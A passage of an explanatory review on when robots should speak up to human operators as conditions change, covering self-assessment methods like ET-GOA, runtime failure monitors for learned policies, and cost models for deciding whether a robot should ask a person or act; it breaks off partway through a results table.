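# When robots should communicate more with people as tasks or surroundings change

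## What kinds of change call for more communication from a robot?

A robot that does part of a job on its own still relies on an operator, a person who sets the task, follows its progress and steps in when the robot gets stuck. The operator may stand beside the robot or watch it on a screen far away. They communicate through messages, and a pattern of messages that suits a routine job may not suit the same job after something changes.

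Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, describe a rescue team that sends a ground robot to search a disaster area. The operator watches video and telemetry from a safe distance and decides whether to let the robot drive itself or steer it by hand. Before setting out, the robot simulates its planned route and reports a self-assessment, which is its estimate of how likely it is to complete the task acceptably. Then debris falls across the route, and the estimate is out of date. The operator has no newer one, keeps trusting it, and may let the robot drive into ground it cannot handle. An operator who has seen an unexpected failure may also avoid using the robot later, even for jobs it does well.

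### Changes in the task, the surroundings, the robot and the person

Conlon and colleagues name damage to the robot, changes in its task, and changes in its surroundings, such as debris, as reasons to reconsider how much it should do alone. Changes in the person it works for can be another reason.

A change of task can be as small as a new request. In *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming*, Matsumoto and Riek (2022) imagine a person with a disability whose robot arm has learned only to help pick things up, and who now wants it to dust a shelf. The arm might help, or it might make the job harder and knock things over. Whether it should try depends on how delicate the objects are and how much risk the person accepts, so Matsumoto and Riek suggest that the robot tell the person how uncertain it is about the new task.

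Their example of changed surroundings is a hospital that buys a new type of patient monitor. Its telemedicine robot was trained to read only the old displays. This is a distribution shift, which means that the system now operates in conditions that differ from those in which designers trained or calibrated it. The fallen debris is also a shift, because the simulation used for the forecast had a clear path. A shift does not always cause failure. The robot may still read the new monitor correctly, but neither the robot nor the staff can easily tell whether it does. If a factory slightly alters a part that a robot grips, a worker may wrongly assume that the robot can still grip it because a person could.

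The robot itself can change while its surroundings stay the same. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) mentions degraded sensing as one reason a robot stops making progress in a tunnel. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a broken LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The robot cannot replace the part, so it has to ask a person to do it.

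People also revise their plans, switch to another way of doing a job, or change their minds. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists such changes among the ordinary sources of uncertainty when people and robots work together. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a kitchen robot that cannot tell whether its partner is making oatmeal or a parfait asks whether the dish should be warm or chilled. *PACT* (2026) applies a similar idea over a whole day. Its robot asks about a person's true intent when its predictions contradict one another or do not fit its record of the person, and it can ask only a limited number of questions each day.

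Changes in a person's preferences are harder to detect from sensor readings. When someone stops wanting cold breakfasts, their kitchen looks the same to the robot's camera, but the robot should now respond differently. It can learn of the change only from what the person does or says.

A robot may need to change its messages when its usual helper goes off shift and someone else takes over, even if its task, surroundings and own condition stay the same. In a browser game run by Ekpo and colleagues, one player wrote a help request for a robot and others acted on it. Some readers saw task information, such as the labels of robot parts, and others did not. On the 321 requests that went to both groups, the informed readers succeeded 76.9% of the time and the uninformed readers 60.1%. Both groups read the same requests, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap. The evidence comes from a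 game, though, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each reader's overall success rate instead of matching requests.

A change can also make the work easier. Conlon and colleagues showed a change for the worse and then one for the better in ten live runs with a small wheeled robot. Someone placed a cardboard box in the robot's path, and it could not drive around it. Its position no longer matched its predictions, which triggered a new self-assessment (the next section explains how), and it reported "very bad confidence". The operator steered it past the box and handed back control. The robot reassessed and reported "very good confidence", and the operator let it finish alone. One of the researchers played the operator, so the runs show that the mechanism works, but not whether other operators would decide better with it. An operator who learns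 that the route is clear can look elsewhere, and the robot can go back to sending less.

### What a robot can send

Messages differ most in what they require of the person, and the table lists five kinds. The last two examples come from *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, in which Fong, Thorpe and Baur gave a remotely driven robot a fixed list of questions to ask.

| Message | What the person has to do | Example |
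|---|---|---|
| Status report | Nothing beyond reading it | "Very good confidence" |
| Warning | Look, and judge whether to step in | An alert that the robot has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds |
| Information question | Supply a fact or a preference | Warm or chilled? |
| Confirmation request | Approve or refuse an action the robot names | "Motion control is currently turned off. Shall I enable it?" |
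| Request to take control | Steer the robot, or go to it | "Stopped due to rollover danger. Can you come over and help?" |

Information questions and requests to take control are both help requests, since the robot sends them when it may not manage alone. Help requests are close to confirmation requests, and a designer can often choose which kind the robot sends when it is unsure. Fong and colleagues describe a robot that encounters tall grass and cannot tell whether it is dangerous. If the robot asks "Is there an obstacle ahead?", the person supplies a fact and the robot still decides what to do, whereas "Can I drive through?" leaves the decision to the person.

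"More communication" can therefore mean more messages, such as a fresh self-assessment each time the old one goes stale, or fuller messages. In one task of the game that Ekpo and colleagues ran, players had to connect two robot parts with invented names. Readers without the labels did better when a request gave a part's colour or shape along with its name. The players chose their own wording, so this is an association, but a name alone would not help someone who had never heard it to identify the part.

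The robot can also change the kind of message, from a report to a question, or from speech to some other signal. Matsumoto and Riek compare a marine biologist who steers an underwater vehicle with a clinician who examines a patient through a robot. Sounds from the robot may suit the biologist, who is probably working alone, but could interrupt the clinician's conversation with the patient. Movement can carry a message too. Leusmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot moved faster or slower according to its confidence, and people understood the signal.

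### Levels of autonomy and who speaks first

How much a robot needs to communicate depends on how much it does alone. Its level of autonomy is the share of the sensing, deciding and acting that it carries out without a person. A widely used ten-level scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* summarizes the scale as running from a machine that only carries out what the operator requires to one that makes all the decisions. The levels in between are largely rules about communication. On the ten-point version in *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a robot at level 4 proposes a decision and the person remains free to choose another. At level 6, the robot gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so an operator who is looking elsewhere has in effect agreed.

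*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a simpler scale for kitchen robots controlled through eye tracking and brain signals. At the lowest level, the user steers the robot around the room, picks out objects and commands each action. At the middle level, the user selects a landmark and the robot finds its own way there. At the highest level, the user only chooses a food or drink. The user sends the robot fewer messages at each higher level. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* draws the same contrast between a teleoperated robot, which needs its operator's attention for the entire task, and a delivery robot, which takes occasional orders and works unwatched between them.

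In many systems, the operator picks the robot's level of autonomy at startup and cannot change it during a task. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) reviews designs of this kind, in which the robot takes no more initiative than, say, stopping to prevent a collision. A fixed level works as long as it suits the conditions. The alternative is variable autonomy, which allows the level to change during a task.

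Researchers classify such designs by who may make the change, but their terms differ. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) uses the terms human-initiative, AI-initiative and mixed-initiative, the last meaning that either the person or the AI may make the change. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) calls the first two types adaptable and adaptive. In shared control, by contrast, the person and robot work on the task together, as when the person steers and the robot corrects the path.

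A robot can start a conversation even if it has no authority to change its own level of autonomy. In the cardboard-box runs, only the operator could switch the robot between autonomous driving and manual control, but the robot spoke first, and its report prompted the switch. Letting robots speak first has a practical benefit, because a person who has to start every exchange must also keep track of what information the robot lacks. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people teach household robots about their belongings, treats this tracking as a burden in itself and examines whether questions from the robot relieve it or merely replace it with interruptions.

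An older experiment suggests that people leave it to the robot to start communication. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) had eight volunteers drive a robot around a cluttered laboratory and told them they could ask it about its condition, its progress and the state of the system. Only one volunteer did so more than once. Another explained that he expected the robot to tell him about anything important. If operators generally think this way, they will take a robot's silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

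### From supervision to dialogue

The idea that a robot should report to a supervisor came partly from the difficulty of controlling machines at a distance. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how hard it is to steer a remote machine when signals arrive late, and that the same problem then occurred in space with the lunar craft Surveyor. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan described a way around it called supervisory control, in which a person sends goals, constraints and plans, and the machine works out the movements with its own sensors. The machine reports what it has accomplished and what difficulties it has met, and sends raw sensor data if the supervisor wants them.

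In *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999), the robot works as a peer and sends requests to the human, whom the system treats as a limited and imprecise source of information, much like a noisy sensor. In one trial, a cardboard cat stood in the robot's way. The robot detected an obstacle with its sonar, stopped, sent a camera image and asked whether it could drive through. The person looked at the image and answered yes, and the robot drove on.

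The robot also adapted its questions to the person. Each user had a profile with scores from 0 to 100 for accuracy and expertise, and a limit on how often the robot could interrupt. A novice scored 30 on both scales and an expert 100. Each question had minimum scores. "Can I drive through?" required 50 for expertise, which ruled out the novice. A request for help with stalled motors had no minimum scores, because anyone can walk over and look. The system put urgent questions at the front of the queue and deleted expired ones. The robot also had to keep itself safe if nobody answered. The profiles were crude and did not change during use, so the system could not account for an expert getting tired.

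### The needless interruption and the missing question

That kind of fatigue appeared in the 2003 experiment. The robot's battery voltage dipped whenever it made a hard turn, and each dip could trigger the same question about low power. One volunteer compared the messages to spam and said he ignored them. When the robot asked another volunteer for a new temperature limit, she set it very high so the robot would not bother her again. This was worse than not answering, because it weakened a safeguard. In other settings, an interruption can harm a third person. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) cites research linking interruptions of nurses with errors in giving medication.

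The opposite error is a question that never reaches the person, either because the robot fails to register a change, as with the debris and the stale forecast, or because it asks and nobody notices. Some of the eight volunteers were so absorbed in driving that they missed the blinking light announcing a question, and the question expired. One error can lead to the other, because a person who has learned to ignore repeated messages will also miss an important one.

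Jiang and colleagues tested how alerts affected exploration and workload with 20 people who supervised a four-legged robot outdoors while checking its object detections on a screen. Each person worked three ten-minute sessions. The robot covered an average of 569 square metres without alerts, 596 with a fixed rule that sent 17 alerts per session, and 678 with a learned rule that sent about 11. Mental workload, scored on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, was 51.5 without alerts, 43.8 with the fixed rule and 39.5 with the learned one. Participants said that alerts saved them from having to watch the robot all the time. Most participants were novices and the study tested only one kind of task, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a quiet robot reduces its operator's workload.

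A robot designed to speak up more readily will usually skip fewer necessary questions but ask more needless ones. The right balance depends on the job. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a rover on Mars should reassess itself after slight surprises, whereas a food-delivery robot in San Francisco should ignore more of them to avoid needless delays.

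## How can a robot tell that its situation has changed?

A robot can detect a change by predicting what it should observe and checking whether the prediction holds. Some robots predict this with a simulator that models the robot and its surroundings. Robots that learn their movements from examples often have no such simulator, so their monitors usually compare camera images or the robot's planned actions with those from earlier successful runs. Either way, a designer has to choose how large a mismatch should prompt a message.

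### Simulate, compare, simulate again

Conlon and colleagues call their method Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, or ET-GOA. "Event-triggered" means that the robot reassesses itself when something unexpected happens, and not on a fixed schedule. Before the task, a designer chooses which quantities the robot should watch, how surprising an observation must be to matter, and what result the person would accept, such as arrival within 60 seconds. The robot then follows these steps:

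1. It simulates the task several times from its starting position.
2. It stores the predicted state for each moment, along with how much the simulated runs differ.
3. It works out its confidence in an acceptable result and reports it to the operator.
4. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that moment.
5. If an observation is surprising enough, it simulates the rest of the task from its current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports its new confidence. Otherwise it carries on.

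In the main experiments, the robot simulated ten drives at each assessment. When its camera recognized a new obstacle, the system added a copy to the simulation. Checking the robot's position took about 0.003 seconds and a full reassessment about 46 seconds, so the robot checked its position every second but ran simulations only when needed.

### The surprise index

The check in step 4 uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes that are less likely under the model than the one observed. It runs from 0 (most surprising) to 1 (least surprising), so the robot reassesses when the index falls below a threshold.

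Suppose the simulation predicts that the robot will be 2.0 m along its path, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, but the robot is only at 1.0 m, two standard deviations short. About 4.6% of predicted outcomes are at least that far from 2.0 m in either direction, so the index is 0.046. This is below a threshold of 0.25, so the robot reassesses. At 1.7 m the index would be 0.55 and the robot would continue. In this example, the robot tolerates an error of about 0.58 m with a threshold of 0.25 and about 0.98 m with a threshold of 0.05.

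If the robot watches several quantities, it uses the lowest of their indices. Watching more quantities gives it more chances to notice a change but also causes more false triggers. Even with perfect predictions, the index for one quantity falls below 0.05 on 5% of checks. With ten independent quantities, at least one index does on about 40% of checks.

If the predicted spread is too narrow, ordinary variation looks surprising, and if it is too wide, the robot misses real changes. When Conlon and colleagues compared thresholds, they set a minimum spread in case the simulator's predicted spread was too narrow.

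### Turning simulated outcomes into a confidence score

After a simulation, the robot has to reduce many possible outcomes to one score. Let U be the average margin by which the simulated runs beat the person's target, counting runs that miss it as zero. Let L be the average shortfall, counting runs that meet the target as zero. Suppose the target is 60 seconds, and eight of ten simulated drives arrive 10 seconds early while two arrive 20 seconds late. Then U is 8, L is 4 and the ratio U/L is 2. (ET-GOA uses a version for ranked outcomes that adds a small constant to U.)

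The published formula for the next step appears to contain an error. Conlon and colleagues write that the ratio U/L runs from negative to positive infinity, and they convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−U/L)). But U and L are never negative, so neither is their ratio, and the formula cannot give a score below 0.5. A robot using it could never report "very bad confidence", which requires a score below 0.25, yet the robot did report that when the cardboard box blocked its path.

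An earlier paper by the same researchers does not resolve the problem. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, also describe a ratio that can take any value, and print a formula for a scale from −1 to +1. With the target they used, it cannot produce a negative score. A fuller account of the method by Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, states that the ratio runs from 0 to infinity and takes its logarithm before converting it. The logarithm is negative whenever L is larger than U, so the score can use the whole scale. In its simplest form, and on a scale from 0 to 1, this version becomes:

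score = U / (U + L)

The drives in the example score 8/12, or 0.67, which counts as "good confidence". If debris causes two drives to arrive 10 seconds early and eight to arrive 20 seconds late, the score falls to 2/18, or 0.11, which is "very bad confidence". For the same drives, the formula as printed in the ET-GOA paper would give 0.53, or "fair confidence". The robot reported very low confidence in the trials, so its software probably used a version with the logarithm.

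Even the corrected score is not a probability of success, because it also depends on how far the robot beats or misses its target. Israelsen and Ahmed give the example of a robot that is equally likely to beat its target by 25 points or miss it by 5. Its score on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.83, or "very good confidence", although it will miss the target half the time. An operator who takes the label to mean "likely to succeed" would be misled. For tasks where only success or failure matters, a designer can use a variant that ignores the size of the margin.

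### What the ET-GOA trials measured

Conlon and colleagues first tested whether the index responds to unexpected conditions. A simulated robot drove through a patch that halved its speed and disturbed its movements. The robot's model included the patch in one condition but not in another. In a third condition, a wall missing from the model blocked the path. The researchers then repeated the test on a real wheeled robot, with sandbags as the patch and a cardboard box as the wall. The table gives the mean index, which they call model quality, over 20 runs per condition.

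| Condition | Simulated robot | Live robot |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected disturbance | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected blocked path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The ground was equally difficult in the first two conditions, so the drop shows that the index responds to surprise and not just to difficulty. The smaller drop on the live robot suggests that a threshold chosen in simulation may not suit a real one. The high scores in the first row show that the predictions were broad. If the predicted spread had matched the robot's actual variation, the mean would have been 0.5 or lower. Broad predictions cause few false triggers but can hide small changes.

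A second simulation compared seven thresholds from 0 to 1. At 0 the robot assessed itself only once, before setting off, and at 1 it reassessed at almost every check. Higher thresholds took more computing time but brought the robot's reports closer to the scores it would have given if it had reassessed at every step with the same simulator. The experiment therefore measured how out of date the reports were, not whether the robot's confidence matched how often it succeeded (its calibration). The driving time also excluded computing time. On a real job, the robot would have to wait 46 seconds for a new forecast or keep driving on the old one.

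These trials tested the trigger. The ten runs with an operator were only a demonstration, and experiments on how confidence reports affect people come later.

What a robot watches also affects how early it can give a warning. In the cardboard-box runs, the robot watched its position, so the index fell only after the robot had stopped. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) had earlier simulated a delivery vehicle that counted the craters and dust patches in view and compared the counts with its map, so it could reassess itself before reaching them. When obstacles moved without warning, a vehicle that reassessed itself and could switch to another destination made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start. When nothing moved, the two performed equally well. The reassessing vehicle's confidence also rose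 again when obstacles disappeared.

A low index shows that something has changed but not what. The new forecast is only as accurate as the updated model, and the obstacles in the live trials carried visual tags that made them easy to identify. If something the robot cannot recognize slows it down, it will simulate the same clear path again from further back, and its new report may be too optimistic.

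### Monitors for learned robot policies

Many newer robots run a learned policy, a neural network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. Developers cannot list every way such a policy might fail, and deliberately causing failures to collect examples can be dangerous. They can instead use out-of-distribution detection, which flags observations unlike those from training or successful runs. A more specific method, failure prediction, estimates whether the current run will fail.

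*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in a system called FIPER, designed to raise an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are also uncertain.

FIPER uses two small neural networks to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. The first has random, fixed settings and turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers, using only observations from successful runs. Its error is larger in new situations than in familiar ones, so FIPER uses that error as a novelty score.

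To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate many possible action sequences for the same observation and calculates their entropy. Entropy is low when the sequences form a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. Ordinary variance would be misleading because it can also be high when the robot has two very different good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

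FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period, so a single odd image does not cause an alarm. It sets its thresholds from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The tests covered five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair, and varied object sizes and starting positions to provoke failures. The table compares four versions. The last column shows when the alarm came, as a share of the maximum task time, in the failed runs that FIPER caught.

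| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures missed | False alarms in successful runs | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Sensitive | 9% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Strict | 28% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score is high | Constant over time | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Sensitive | 0% | 95% | 2% |

The first version would have sent the operator a needless message in about one successful run in three. The strict version roughly halves that rate but misses three times as many failures and warns later. Römer and colleagues suggest requiring only one high score where a failure could injure someone or damage something expensive.

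A policy can also fail steadily and confidently, by repeating an action that does not help. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks for such failures separately. It uses one detector for erratic movement and a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret images and text, to judge whether the robot is making progress. Combining detectors catches more kinds of failure, but their false alarms can add up. Römer and colleagues also object that vision-language models react only after an error is visible.

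A robot can also monitor its policy's internal activity. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) splits that activity into thousands of separate features and names those that reliably match a fact, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". Its monitor, MIND, learns from successful and failed runs how these features behave when a task goes wrong. In simulated tests with one policy, MIND detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. The typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, so MIND mostly detected failures quickly rather than predicting them.

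MIND did less well on a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best version caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. It typically gave the alarm two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. With so few attempts, these rates are very uncertain.

Named features could also help a robot explain a problem. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, MIND can report that the gripper is closing too early. However, its notes identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases with one simulated policy and 3 of 8 on the stove task. For now, an operator could treat the alarm as a reason to check on the robot but should not rely on the explanation.

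### Early warning or elapsed time?

A monitor can score well in tests by detecting only that a run has lasted a long time. Test runs usually stop as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue until a time limit, so an alarm that goes off late will go off mostly in failed runs.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested this by replacing FIPER with a clock that used no sensors. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On one of these, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. In 816 new simulated runs with a different policy, the clock scored 0.500 when all runs lasted the same length of time and 0.965 when successful runs stopped early.

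FIPER did better on a measure that rewards early alarms, where the clock was never significantly better and was clearly worse on two tasks. But FIPER's early warnings were weak. Among runs still going after a quarter of the maximum time, its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.533 to 0.669 on the four tasks with enough data. Li and colleagues conclude that no one has yet shown that such monitors give useful warning when a failure begins. MIND does seem to detect more than elapsed time. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a rule that raised an alarm once a run outlasted 95% of successful ones. MIND reacted 10 to 28 steps after a failure began, while the rule took 49 to 158.

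Elapsed time is still useful. Even without a camera, a robot can accurately report that a task is taking longer than usual, but by then it may be too late to save the attempt.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) returned simulated robots to earlier points in failed runs to see whether they could still succeed. With one policy, only 14 of 66 failures had any point from which the robot was likely to succeed by simply carrying on. In those 14, the last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. A monitor that watched for lack of progress caught 87.9% of failures, but its average alarm came at step 133. A scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, let go and backed away, raised the number of recoverable failures to 33. A person might rescue more, but the study did not test this.

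The monitors also raised more false alarms than intended. The researchers tuned each one to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new runs, the progress monitor raised them in 7.25%, and a monitor that used the policy's internal activity averaged 26.5% on tasks it had not seen before. *SAFECAST* (2026) gives a general reason for such gaps, which is that developers usually calibrate failure detectors under the original conditions. The thresholds may therefore be wrong after conditions change, when the robot most needs the detectors.

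Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that if the robot restarts the task, false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs would waste more time than the detector saved, even if it caught every failure immediately. The calculation assumes that failures only waste time, because every failure in the simulations was a timeout. The result would be different if failures caused damage, or if the robot asked a person a quick question instead of restarting.

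### What monitors miss

A monitor can miss a change in something that nobody chose to watch. An ET-GOA robot that watches only its position will not report dropping its cargo if it stays on schedule, because its surprise index will remain high. Learned monitors have similar gaps. In a cup-stacking task, MIND detected every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because those attempts ended before reaching any state it had learned to recognize.

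A monitor can also have the opposite problem and detect a change that does not affect the outcome. A new tablecloth may look unfamiliar to a robot that can still set the table. In tests by Römer and colleagues, a detector that relied on novelty alone raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. ET-GOA partly guards against this by simulating the consequences of a surprise before it reports. If the surprise does not matter, its confidence should stay about the same. The published algorithm sends a report anyway, but a designer could suppress the report when confidence has not changed. FIPER has no simulator for this check and relies on action uncertainty instead.

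ET-GOA also misses changes in what the person wants, which sensors may not show. Suppose an operator who had allowed the robot 60 seconds to arrive now needs it there within 40. The robot is exactly where it expected to be, so nothing triggers a reassessment, and its last report of "very good confidence" still refers to the old deadline. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, acknowledge that the work on outcome scores assumed the robot understood the user's intent perfectly. Their framework also includes a score for how well the robot has interpreted its task, but Conlon and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully implemented it. The screen in their demonstration had a control for changing the target and a button for requesting a new assessment, so the operator had to tell the robot about the change.

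## When is a question worth the interruption?

An alarm indicates that something may have gone wrong, but not whether the robot should involve a person. Asking a question takes someone's attention and delays the job, while acting without asking risks a mistake. A designer can compare the two options by rating how bad each possible outcome would be and weighting that rating by the outcome's probability.

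### The ask-or-act threshold

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) makes this comparison for a robot arm that has just failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. The robot has a diagnosis of the cause and one prepared repair for each possible cause, such as squeezing harder if its grip was too weak or changing how it lifts if the object was heavier than expected. It can act on its diagnosis at once or ask a person one question first.

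Penalties are measured in retries. A correct repair counts as 1, and a question adds 3. A wrong repair adds 10, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start again. When asked, the person names the right cause 80% of the time, names a wrong cause 5% of the time, and gives an unhelpful reply such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time. The robot follows any answer that names a cause and otherwise uses its own diagnosis.

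Let p be the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right. The average cost of acting at once is:

acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

The average cost of asking is the price of the question plus the cost that follows each kind of answer:

asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two costs are equal when p is about 0.59, and the robot should ask when p is lower. The cost of asking depends only weakly on p because the robot's own diagnosis matters only when the person's reply is unhelpful.

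Pathak and Krishna trace the threshold to the value of information, an idea Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Information is worth as much as it improves the decision that follows, so an answer that could not change what the robot does is worth nothing. Here the value of an answer is the loss from acting without it minus the loss from acting after it, or 8 − 8.5p, where p is the probability that the robot is right without asking. A robot that is right 40% of the time gains 4.6 from an answer, more than the 3 it loses by asking, so it should ask. One that is right 80% of the time gains only 1.2, so it should not.

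When p is above about 0.94, the value is negative, so asking would do harm even if it didn't interrupt the person. The person's definite answers are right 80 times out of 85, or 94% of the time, and a robot more accurate than that does worse by following them. It could avoid this by ignoring the answer, but the model does not include that option.

### What a change does to the decision

The table shows how the same reasoning applies to several changes. The first two cases and the threshold for a busier person come from Pathak and Krishna, and the rest are additional examples.

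| Situation | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Ask if p is below | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions, p = 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 0.59 | Act |
| Diagnosis becomes less reliable, p = 0.4 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 0.59 | Ask |
| p stays at 0.8, but a wrong repair adds 30 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 0.82 | Ask |
| p = 0.4, and the person is busier, so a question costs 6 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 0.24 | Act |
| p = 0.4, and a new helper is right 40% of the time, unhelpful 50% and wrong 10% | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.20 | Act |

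When p falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the cost of acting rises by 4.0 and the cost of asking by only 0.6, so the robot should now ask rather than act. In the third row, the robot's diagnosis is as accurate as before, but it should still ask since mistakes have become more serious, perhaps because it now handles glass instead of plastic. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images or uncertain movements could miss this reason to ask.

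With the original answer rates, the threshold depends only on the ratio of two costs. If C is the cost of a question and W is the extra cost of a wrong repair:

threshold = (16 − 20 × C/W) / 17

Tripling the penalty for a mistake therefore has the same effect as cutting the penalty for a question to a third. Once the penalty for a question exceeds 80% of what a wrong repair adds, asking is never worthwhile. A designer who cannot quantify either penalty may still be able to judge their ratio, for instance by considering how many needless questions would be as bad as one wrong repair.

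In the last two rows, the robot should act on a diagnosis that is probably wrong, which is an uncomfortable result. The model allows only two choices, and both have serious drawbacks. A real robot might be able to stop in a safe position and wait until the person is free. Waiting has drawbacks too, and Pathak and Krishna note that a robot holding an unstable object may need to reach a safe point before it speaks.

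### Checking another sensor first

A robot can sometimes get the missing information without asking a person. Pathak and Krishna add a third option, in which the robot checks another of its sensors, with a penalty of 0.5, and then acts.

Whether this helps depends on what the sensor can detect. The simulated grasps failed because the gripper was too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery. These causes hardly showed in camera images, and the best image classifier, a program trained to name the cause, was right 54.5% of the time. A classifier that used force and gripper measurements was right 98.6% of the time. A robot with both would incur an average penalty of about 1.6 if it read the force data and acted. If it asked a person instead, the average penalty would be about 2.2, even with no penalty for the question itself, because the person is sometimes unhelpful or wrong.

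The advantage is smaller if the robot makes poor use of the measurements. One general-purpose AI model identified 31% of the causes from images and 51% when it also received a text summary of the force data. For a robot with that accuracy, acting on images alone costs about 7.9, reading the force data first costs 6.4, and asking a person costs 5.5. The person is still the best source at a question cost of 3, but once a question costs more than about 3.8, the sensor is better. (None of the six AI models tested adjusted its questions properly to their cost, as a later section describes.)

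The simulator did not show signs of weight or grip, such as a sagging arm, so the gap between the camera and the force sensor might be smaller on a real robot.

### Decisions that follow one another

The threshold applies to each failure as a separate decision, but during a longer job, a question can also affect later choices. It may interrupt the person halfway through a step, make the next question less welcome, or give the robot information that it can use for several minutes. The robot might also learn the answer without asking, by waiting to see what the person does.

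A common way to decide whether to ask is to model the job as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model divides the job into steps, each with a current situation, a set of possible actions, a probability for each situation that might follow, and a reward or penalty. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current situation and action, so the description of the situation must include anything from the past that still matters. "Partially observable" means that the robot cannot observe everything about the situation, and a person's intention is often hidden. The robot keeps a probability for each possible intention, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the best expected total of rewards and penalties over the steps ahead. One possible action is to ask a question, which brings a penalty now but may improve later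 actions.

In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) present CommPlan, a system that uses a POMDP to decide whether to communicate, when, and what to say. They tested it in a mock kitchen where a person made sandwiches from toy ingredients and a robot arm poured candy in place of juice. The two had to prepare four meals quickly but could not work at the same station at once. The robot could see where the person was but not where they would go next.

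CommPlan chose between movements and messages in the same calculation. The robot could announce where it was going, ask "Where are you going?", or request that the person make the next sandwich at a particular station. The robot can learn the person's plan by asking a question, whereas making a request may change that plan.

The planner needed a model of how people behave. Unhelkar and colleagues recorded three people preparing meals without any messages and used the recordings to learn how people choose their next station. They set the effects of messages by hand because realistic examples of people talking with a robot are hard to collect. For instance, they assumed that a person would answer 90% of questions and that 90% of the replies the robot registered would be correct.

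They also made a message more expensive if it came soon after the last one. If t is the number of seconds since the robot last spoke, the cost during the first three seconds is:

cost = 15^(1 − t/3)

The penalty for speaking again is 15 immediately after a message, about 6 after one second and 2.5 after two. From three seconds on, it stays at 1. The robot can still speak twice in quick succession, but only if the second message is worth the higher penalty.

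### The shared kitchen experiment

Fifteen people worked with the robot under three policies in random order, completing two consecutive trials under each. Under the silent policy, the robot never spoke. Under the hand-crafted policy, it followed fixed rules. It asked where the person was going if it rated every destination less than 35% likely, announced each new activity, and requested a particular station if it expected a clash while the person was at the pantry. After each message, it stayed quiet for a set interval. Under the third policy, CommPlan made the choices.

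The team lost points for every moment until the meals were ready and for any collision, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Mean team score | Mean time | Mean number of robot messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 s | 0 |
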